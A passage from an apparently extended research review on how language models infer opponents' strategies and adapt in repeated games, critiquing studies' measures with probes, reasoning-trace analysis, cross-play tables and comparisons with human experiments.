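The middle row shows that a player who ignored the history and chose the move with the higher average payoff would have done far better than Llama. In half of these randomly drawn games, one move is better whatever the opponent does. So most of Llama's loss came from failing to compare the payoffs in the prompt rather than from failing to use what it had learned about the opponent. Keeping only the games in which the best move depends on what the opponent does would give a cleaner measure.

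Llama's preference for the letter A explains part of the loss. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best response to the decoded belief, but the probability it gave B when B was the best response was much lower and varied widely. Llama still favored A when the prompt listed B first.

A probe can also find information the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used the decoded belief, the researchers shifted the hidden state in the direction the probe associates with a different opponent, then checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it makes against such an opponent. They did in about 70% of trials in the repeated games, compared with 50% expected by chance. The decoded belief, or something closely related to it, therefore affects the model's choices, but only weakly. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the choices much more but didn't consistently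 raise payoffs.

The gap was much smaller in a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini. It would have gained from best-responding to its own stated belief in only 8.5% of games when it had two moves to choose from, but in 28.1% when it had three. In all of these tests, random players generated the histories and the language model chose only the next move, so the results don't show how a gap would build up over a game that the model had played from the start.

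Other evidence suggests that inference is the harder step for a stronger model. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the history of a hide-and-seek game and, in one version of the test, also told it what the opponent currently expected it to do. This information raised the share of best choices from 66.7% to 96.3%. Each version had only 54 decisions, but the difference is large. The opponent's beliefs changed during the game, which makes them much harder to infer than the fixed probabilities that Sobotka and colleagues used. Which step fails therefore seems to depend on the opponent as well as the model.

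The scoring method can also create or hide a gap between a model's stated beliefs and its choices. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) checks whether a choice is a best response to the belief a model stated, using the whole distribution if the model gave one. In the game with green and red, suppose a model thinks its opponent will play red with a probability of 55%. Red is the best response if the opponent does play red, but under the model's full belief, green earns 4.35 points on average and red only 4.10. Scoring the choice against only the opponent's most likely move would count green as a mistake.

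A consistency score also needs a baseline, since random choices in a two-move game usually match the stated belief half the time. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) reports such baselines for language models in games with hidden information, including simple forms of poker. The models' actions did not follow their stated beliefs more often when those beliefs were more accurate.

### Beliefs in the course of reasoning

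*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* covers 250 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with 30 rounds. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason in writing played 50 games against each of five strategies, using the payoffs from the first section of this report. Every prompt included the last ten rounds and a stated 70% chance that the game would continue.

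The table shows the model's answers before and after it reasoned, averaged over rounds. The last two columns give the probability of the best move against the true strategy.

| Opponent | Identified, before | Identified, after | Best move, before | Best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
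| GRIM | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning helped the model recognise and exploit an unconditional cooperator. The model rarely identified the random player's strategy but usually defected against it, which is the best move. The high figure for GRIM overstates how well the model played. Once the model has defected, GRIM defects forever and defection becomes the best reply, so the model scores well on this measure after a mistake that it can't undo.

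Tit-for-tat was the only opponent against which reasoning made the model's choices worse. The model's probability of cooperating halved, but it identified tit-for-tat about as accurately as before, so a wrong belief can't be the whole reason for the drop.

The model's belief generally changed before its choice did. For all five opponents, changes in the belief predicted later changes in the intended move better than the reverse. The belief typically settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against a constant defector and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat, while the choice settled only at the very end. This order may partly reflect the prompt, which asked the model to think about "what your opponent is likely to do" and then about its own best action. Researchers could test this by reversing the two parts of the request and checking whether the belief still changes first.

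Removing single sentences provides more direct evidence that the reasoning matters. In one round against an unconditional cooperator, the researchers deleted the model's sentence noting that the opponent had been cooperating consistently. This changed the model's predictions in the later sentences where its belief settled. They also decoded the words that the model's hidden states were making more likely. In a round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared among these words 605 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model wrote it, so the written reasoning doesn't include everything the model is processing.

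The researchers argue that the model commits to a hypothesis too early and rarely abandons it. Against tit-for-tat, the average probability of the right answer fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten. The probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73, and the model expressed less and less doubt. But the model starts its reasoning again in every round, so it can't simply be holding on to an earlier conclusion. A simpler explanation is that its own moves make the opponent look like a constant defector. If the model defects, tit-for-tat defects in return, and the growing record of mutual defection encourages the model to keep defecting.

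The ten-round window makes this worse. Tit-for-tat, GRIM and a constant defector all fit equally well when the last ten rounds contain only mutual defection. A Bayesian observer who started with equal beliefs would give each a probability of about one third. An agent that gives tit-for-tat less than one half is then correct, but the study counts this as a failure to identify the opponent.

Continuing to defect would still be a mistake for such an observer. The player could instead cooperate once and then return to cooperation only if the opponent responds. With a 70% chance of each further round, this loses 1 point against the other two strategies and gains about 3.6 on average against tit-for-tat, so it is worth trying whenever the probability of tit-for-tat is above 22%. The model's mistake may therefore have been failing to test its hypothesis rather than misreading the evidence.

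In 94.6% of the study's tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had held the right answer at some point earlier in its reasoning. In one example, it was almost certain of tit-for-tat for about seventeen sentences. It then reconsidered its own earlier defection in round 3, and within eight sentences it had abandoned the right answer.

That example looks like a real loss of knowledge, but the 94.6% figure needs a baseline. The model chose among five answers after every sentence of its reasoning, which could run to dozens of sentences. Thirteen independent random guesses would include the right answer 94.5% of the time. But successive answers aren't independent, and in about half of all tit-for-tat rounds the model chose the right answer before any reasoning. A better comparison would therefore use how long the model held the right answer before dropping it, and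 how often it briefly held a wrong answer in rounds that ended correctly.

The study used a single model, much smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Sobotka and colleagues' main models were also fairly small, though they repeated their tests of belief accuracy with full-precision versions of Qwen3 and found similar results. Probes need access to hidden states, which outside researchers don't have for the leading closed models, so they can usually only ask those models what they believe about their opponents.

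### What people expect and what they choose

Economists have asked people about their beliefs for decades, and they pay for accurate answers so that people have a reason to be honest. In Nyarko and Schotter's experiment, 28 people played the game with green and red for 60 rounds, always with the same partner. Before each choice, they wrote down how likely they thought each of the partner's moves was. If a player gave probability r to the move that the partner then made, the player earned

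10 × [1 - (1 - r)²] cents.

Someone who believes green has a 70% chance earns 7.9 cents on average by stating 70%, but 7 cents by stating 100%. Stating one's true belief always gives the highest average payment.

About 75% of people's choices were best responses to their stated beliefs. Only about 55% were best responses to the beliefs you would get by counting the partner's past moves, as in fictitious play, and random choices would have been best responses 50% of the time. Stated beliefs also fluctuated from round to round and differed from the count-based beliefs by about 25 percentage points on average. They were slightly less accurate under the payment rule, earning $4.26 when the count-based beliefs would have earned $4.43.

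We can't directly compare that 75% with the results for language models, because the games and the scoring differ. It does show that people don't always act on their stated beliefs either. The human figure may also be too high because, as a reviewer of Nyarko and Schotter's paper pointed out, people might choose a move first and then state a belief that justifies it.

In *Belief formation*, Hyndman, Özbay and colleagues (2012) asked outside observers to predict a player's moves in a repeated game, so that the people stating beliefs had no moves of their own to justify. Their predictions were quite poor on average, but some people did much better than others. The most and least accurate observers started with similar beliefs but updated them differently. With the same design, researchers would be able to tell whether a language model's poor predictions come from a bad prior or bad updating,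 without involving the model's own play.

Asking people for their beliefs can also change how they play. Nyarko and Schotter found little difference when they repeated their game with 26 people and didn't ask for beliefs. But *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2008) used a game where one player could earn 19 points with one move and at most 1 with the other, and found that asking clearly changed that player's choices but not their partner's. The researchers suggest that a large payoff attracts people automatically, and that stating a belief makes them think more carefully about their partner. They also found that beliefs estimated from the partner's past moves could predict a player's choices better than stated beliefs did.

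Language models can react even more strongly to such questions, as DeepSeek did in Sohail and colleagues' inspection game. A belief that a model states just before choosing may therefore exist only because someone asked. Researchers can instead ask a separate copy with the same history, which leaves the game undisturbed, but the copy may state a belief that the player never formed. They could check for both problems by giving the same history to two groups of copies and asking only one group to state a belief before choosing. If the two groups choose differently, the stated belief describes only the copies that had to state one.

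## Opponents that adapt in turn

Most of the opponents so far followed a fixed rule, even if the rule reacted to the player. If the opponent is also learning, the best response changes during the game. For example, if an agent starts playing paper against an opponent that favours rock, the opponent may notice and switch to scissors. The agent's score then depends on how both players learn, so it is a poor measure of either player's learning.

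### What a score can hide

An agent's score can rise because its opponent has become easier to beat. In *SAGE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents play 40 games in a row against an opponent that changed its style at game 20. They used liar's dice, a simplified form of poker, and Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. The table shows net points before and after the change. The equilibrium player follows a precomputed strategy and ignores the opponent. The plain model, DeepSeek V4 Flash with its reasoning mode off, sees only the current game. SAGE is the same model with a procedure that tracks the opponent's style.

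| | Equilibrium player | Plain model | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel | +15, then +92 | +13, then +139 | +62, then +236 |
| Poker | -5, then +15 | -13, then +17 | +4, then +19 |
| Liar's dice | +18, then +24 | +6, then -4 | +10, then +24 |

In Goofspiel and poker, the first two players did much better after the change, even though they can't learn from one game to the next. Much of SAGE's improvement in those games therefore probably came from the easier opponent.

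A flat score can be just as misleading. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate a price 20 times, with a record of their earlier negotiations. The item costs the seller 43 and is worth 63 to the buyer, so every deal divides 20 points between them. Under most combinations of prompts, an agent's average reward hardly changed between the first five negotiations and the last five. The paper treats this as a failure to adapt, but rewards would also stay flat if both agents improved equally. The invented rewards below show how this could happen.

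| Buyer's reward | Seller with 5 past deals | Seller with 20 past deals |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer with 5 past deals** | 10 | 7 |
| **Buyer with 20 past deals** | 13 | 10 |

The experienced buyer earns 3 points more than the inexperienced one against either seller, but the original pair's results don't show this because they are 10 points both early and late. Filling in the other two cells is called cross-play, and the bottom-left cell is a re-test of the experienced buyer against an earlier opponent. This is easy with language models because researchers can create an "earlier version" by shortening the record in the model's prompt.

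Researchers can also include opponents that never change. Singh and colleagues ran a tournament in which language models and classical strategies played one another, with 20 repetitions of each pairing. Such a tournament needs several reference opponents, because doing well against one group doesn't guarantee doing well against another. In poker, SAGE averaged 1.14 points a game against six common playing styles, while the plain model with equilibrium advice averaged 0.95. But SAGE won only 5 of 60 games against that model and lost about 3 points a game.

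The negotiation paper proves that no single policy is best against every opponent. For any policy, there could be an opponent that accepts only the message that policy is least likely to send. Such an opponent is contrived, but none of the seven prompts in the paper's comparison was consistently best either.

### Equations for how two agents adjust

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tried to describe how language models adjust to each other. In their main example, two Gemini Pro agents run rival firms and choose how much to produce. A firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns x(15 - x - y). In equilibrium, each firm produces 5 and earns 25. If they cooperate, each produces 3.75 and earns 28.1, but either could then earn 31.6 by raising only its own output to 5.625.

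The researchers assume that an agent cares about its own profit, puts a weight θ on its rival's profit, and dislikes a difference in output with weight γ. Its chosen output then satisfies

15 - 2x - y - θy - γ(x - y) = 0.

They derived rules for how the weights change by reading the models' reasoning and matching it to their choices. The rules track two signals: E, how far the rival's output was above the cooperative level, and A, how far it was below. For the next round,

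θ = O × (rounds left / all rounds) × exp(-λE),

γ = max(0, ργ + E - αA),

where λ, ρ and α are constants. O is 1 if agents can see how many rivals they have and what each one does, and close to zero if they see only the total. The weight γ drops to zero in the last round, or when matching the rival would cost too much.

The table shows the values of θ that result from one agent's choices. The researchers interpret θ as trust. The last row shows the maximum the rule allows in a ten-round game.

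| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's output | 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| Rival's output in the calculation | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Trust implied by the choices | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Highest trust under the rule | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The rule can't produce the values for rounds 4, 5 and 9. Yao and colleagues don't test it on games left out of the fit, so there is little evidence that it predicts play. The measure of trust is also hard to interpret. It doubled between rounds 3 and 5 because the rival's output fell, while the agent's own output stayed the same. An agent that had stopped adapting in round 3 would have produced the same rise.

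In a more direct test, the researchers controlled the rival's output. When they raised it to 5.625 in round 6, the agent produced 5, and when they then cut it to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75. Yao and colleagues describe the move to 5 as retaliation, with θ = 0 and γ = 1. But 5 is also the equilibrium output, so the agent may simply have stopped cooperating. A single choice can't determine both weights, since θ = 0.1 and γ = 1.9 would fit equally well.

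The number of remaining rounds clearly mattered. One agent raised its output in round 9, and in the last round an agent played the exact best response to an output of 4.5. What agents could observe also mattered. In larger groups, they cooperated when they could see each rival's output but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. An agent can calculate its own profit from the total, so Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to a concern for fairness. However, an agent that doesn't know how many rivals it has can't work out its share of the cooperative total.

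Some of these reactions may come from the instructions. In a second game, where agents bid for a shared resource, the prompt told them to match low bids and punish exploitation. When a prompt asked only for the highest total profit over many rounds, agents changed their choices very slowly.

### Helping a model adapt without retraining

If an added procedure makes a model play much better, the model lacked something on its own, but what it lacked may have nothing to do with adaptation. Interpreting the improvement therefore requires knowing what the baseline could see and do.

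*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* adapts fictitious play to conversation. The agent drafts five messages based on different negotiating strategies. A second model summarises the opponent's habits from the record of past negotiations, then plays the opponent in a simulation of the rest of the negotiation after each draft. The agent sends the draft that earned the most in simulation.

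The table shows reward gains over the plain model, in the paper's units, with margins of error between 0.9 and 2.5. The opponent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also saw the past negotiations.

| | Claude Sonnet 4, buying | Claude Sonnet 4, selling | Qwen3, buying | Qwen3, selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More thinking | +2.0 | -1.5 | -0.4 | +11.2 |
| Five drafts, no simulation | +0.7 | +2.1 | +4.1 | +18.1 |
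| Five drafts, opponent simulated | +3.0 | +2.8 | +10.0 | +18.5 |

When Qwen3 was selling, choosing among drafts without a simulation produced nearly all of the gain, but when it was buying, adding the simulation more than doubled the gain. Claude gained little from any method.

Choosing among drafts can help even in a first negotiation, when there is no record to learn from. The full gain therefore overstates how much the plain model failed to learn about its opponent. A better measure would be how much the gain grows from the first negotiation to the last.

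As the record grew, the simulations more often picked the draft that would have done best against the real opponent, which is more direct evidence that the record was useful. However, with Gemini, four drafts used about 11 times as many tokens as the plain model, and ten drafts used 29 times as many for almost the same gain as four.

SAGE uses a much shorter summary of the opponent. It keeps a probability for each of several playing styles, giving 85% of the weight to evidence from all past games and 15% to the last ten. It also gives the model an equilibrium strategy as a starting point and suggests points it may have overlooked in similar situations. Against six types of opponent, SAGE earned 46% more than the plain model in poker, 128% more in liar's dice and 90% more in Goofspiel.

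These gains don't measure how poorly the model adapts unaided, because the plain model saw no past games and so had nothing to learn from. Removing one part of SAGE at a time is more informative:

| Points per game | Poker | Liar's dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE's gain over the plain model | 0.36 | 0.28 | 1.30 |
| Loss without the opponent summary | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Loss without the equilibrium strategy | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

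In poker and liar's dice, the model's main weakness was the lack of a sound basic strategy. Goofspiel was the only game in which information about the opponent mattered most. Hypothetical Minds, the agent that Cross and colleagues used for rock-paper-scissors, earned slightly more than SAGE in Goofspiel but used about 40 times as many tokens. To measure unaided adaptation, Chen and colleagues would also have to test the plain model with a full record of past games.

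SAGE's estimates also show how hard it is to recognise a change in an opponent. Over a series of liar's dice games against the plain model, SAGE's estimate of its opponent's play shifted from near-equilibrium to aggressive. The plain model keeps no record between games, so its strategy can't have changed. Either the estimate was unreliable, or SAGE changed its own play and so put the opponent in different situations.

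Zhang and colleagues study agents that store written rules, or "skills", and revise them after playing. In the baseline, agents revise their skills without testing the changes. OASE instead proposes four revisions and compares each with the current skills in 64 pairs of simulated games. In each pair, the revised and current skills face the same random events and the same opponents, drawn from the eight most recent saved versions. The agent adopts a revision only if it raises the average payoff by at least 0.005.

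Four agents revised their skills at the same time for 15 generations. In first-price auctions, OASE's final distance from equilibrium was 0.057, compared with 0.133 for the baseline. In the Cournot game, where firms choose quantities, the distances were 0.065 for OASE and 0.077 for the baseline. The four OASE agents together adopted fewer than one revision per generation, while the baseline agents adopted about four.

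The auction result is weaker evidence about adapting to changing opponents than it seems because, as in GPT-4o's auctions, the equilibrium bid is also the best response to rivals who overbid by a fixed share. If all three rivals move from bidding 90% of their values to 80%, the best response stays at 75%. In the Cournot game, the best quantity does depend on what rivals produce, and OASE's advantage was much smaller.

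The baseline's result still matters for unaided adaptation. Its bidding moved further from equilibrium as it revised its skills, so untested revisions can make an agent worse. A comparison with agents that never revised their skills would be useful, because OASE may have done well partly by changing so little. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that rejecting revisions caused the improvement.

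### Choosing a different model each round

An agent could also adapt by changing which model plays. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026), a selector picks one of ten open models in each of 300 rounds and sees only its own results. The simplest successful selector uses Thompson sampling, a method for bandit tasks. It estimates each model's average result and how uncertain that estimate is, draws a random value from each resulting distribution, and picks the model with the highest draw. Models with uncertain estimates sometimes get high draws, so the selector keeps trying them.

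This method assumes that the averages stay the same, which is wrong if the opponent adapts. The researchers therefore also tested three methods for changing conditions. In the Cournot game against other selectors, the scores, which combine profit with the cost of running the models, were:

| Selector | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, all rounds count equally | 72.4 |
| Thompson sampling, last 50 rounds only | 65.9 |
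| Thompson sampling, older rounds count less | 63.1 |
| EXP3, designed for an adversary | 60.2 |

Forgetting old results leaves a selector with less data on each model, even when the opponent changes. If a selector tries ten models equally often, a 50-round window contains only five results for each. The opponents may also have changed too little for forgetting to help. The models were given only the current round, so a selector's play could change only when it picked a different model. Mammadli and colleagues ran each pairing once, so another run could give different scores.

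Plain Thompson sampling scored only 47.7 in this game against opponents that always used the same model. The researchers warn against comparing that with 72.4, because the opponents differed. But Thompson sampling also scored well below always choosing Llama 3.1 8B (72.6) and a selector given the opponent's model in advance (80.7). Even against a fixed opponent, learning which model to use took too many rounds or too many poor choices.

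### People against a predictable partner

People playing against a language model may adapt even if the model doesn't. In Anwar and Georgalos's Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, only the person could learn from one of the seven games to the next, because GPT-5.2 kept no memory between games.

Participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds without communication, 84% with a chat before each game and 85% with a chat before every round. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, people playing each other gained more from repeated chats. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that repeated chats added little here because GPT-5.2 was so predictably cooperative that the players had little to renegotiate.

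People also seemed to use different strategies against GPT-5.2 than against other people. With a chat before every round, an estimated 40% cooperated unconditionally with GPT-5.2, compared with 15% of those who played another person. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against people, at 40%, but was absent against GPT-5.2. This could mean that people learned to trust a reliable partner, but the estimates are uncertain because there were so few defections.

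The effect of a chat before each game appeared in the first round and didn't fade with experience, so it can't have come only from learning during play. People nearly always kept the promises to cooperate that they made in these chats, but they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. A model that treated every threat as certain would predict too much retaliation.

Researchers could study adaptation on both sides by giving GPT-5.2 the record of all seven games with the same person and comparing its play with that of a copy that sees only the current game.

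### Training agents to infer who they face

An agent that adapts well can also become easier to exploit. Suppose a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 85% |
| Only the opponent defected | 50% |
| Only the player defected | 27% |
| Both defected | 0% |

William Press and Freeman Dyson described "extortion" strategies in 2012. With the payoffs used in this report, an opponent that always defects against a player using one such strategy ends up with 1 point a round. An opponent that always cooperates earns about 1.9, while the player earns about 3.7. An opponent that looks only at its own payoff would therefore learn to cooperate on these unequal terms. Extortion works much like strategic teaching, because the player shapes what the opponent learns.

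In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show how this vulnerability can lead to cooperation. They trained small neural networks on 100-round games. Half the opponents were other learning networks, and the rest followed randomly chosen rules that, like the one above, depended only on the previous round. The networks weren't told which kind they faced and had to work it out from the history. They ended up cooperating with each other under both training methods tested.

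Weis and colleagues then studied the process in stages. A network trained only against the random rules learned to identify its opponent and find the best response within a game. The researchers froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one, earning more by exploiting its tendency to adapt. When two extorting networks trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated.

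Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection when the networks trained only against each other. The same happened when they knew from the start which opponent they faced, because they no longer needed to infer it during the game. In this experiment, uncertainty about the opponent helped produce cooperation.

These networks were much smaller than language models. Their weights changed during training, but the final networks adapted through the history alone. Researchers could test whether language models have the same weakness by playing them against the extortion rule above. A model maximizing only its own points should learn to accept 1.9 a round. A model that refuses may have failed to learn the rule, or it may be refusing in order to get better terms, which makes sense only if the opponent can learn too.
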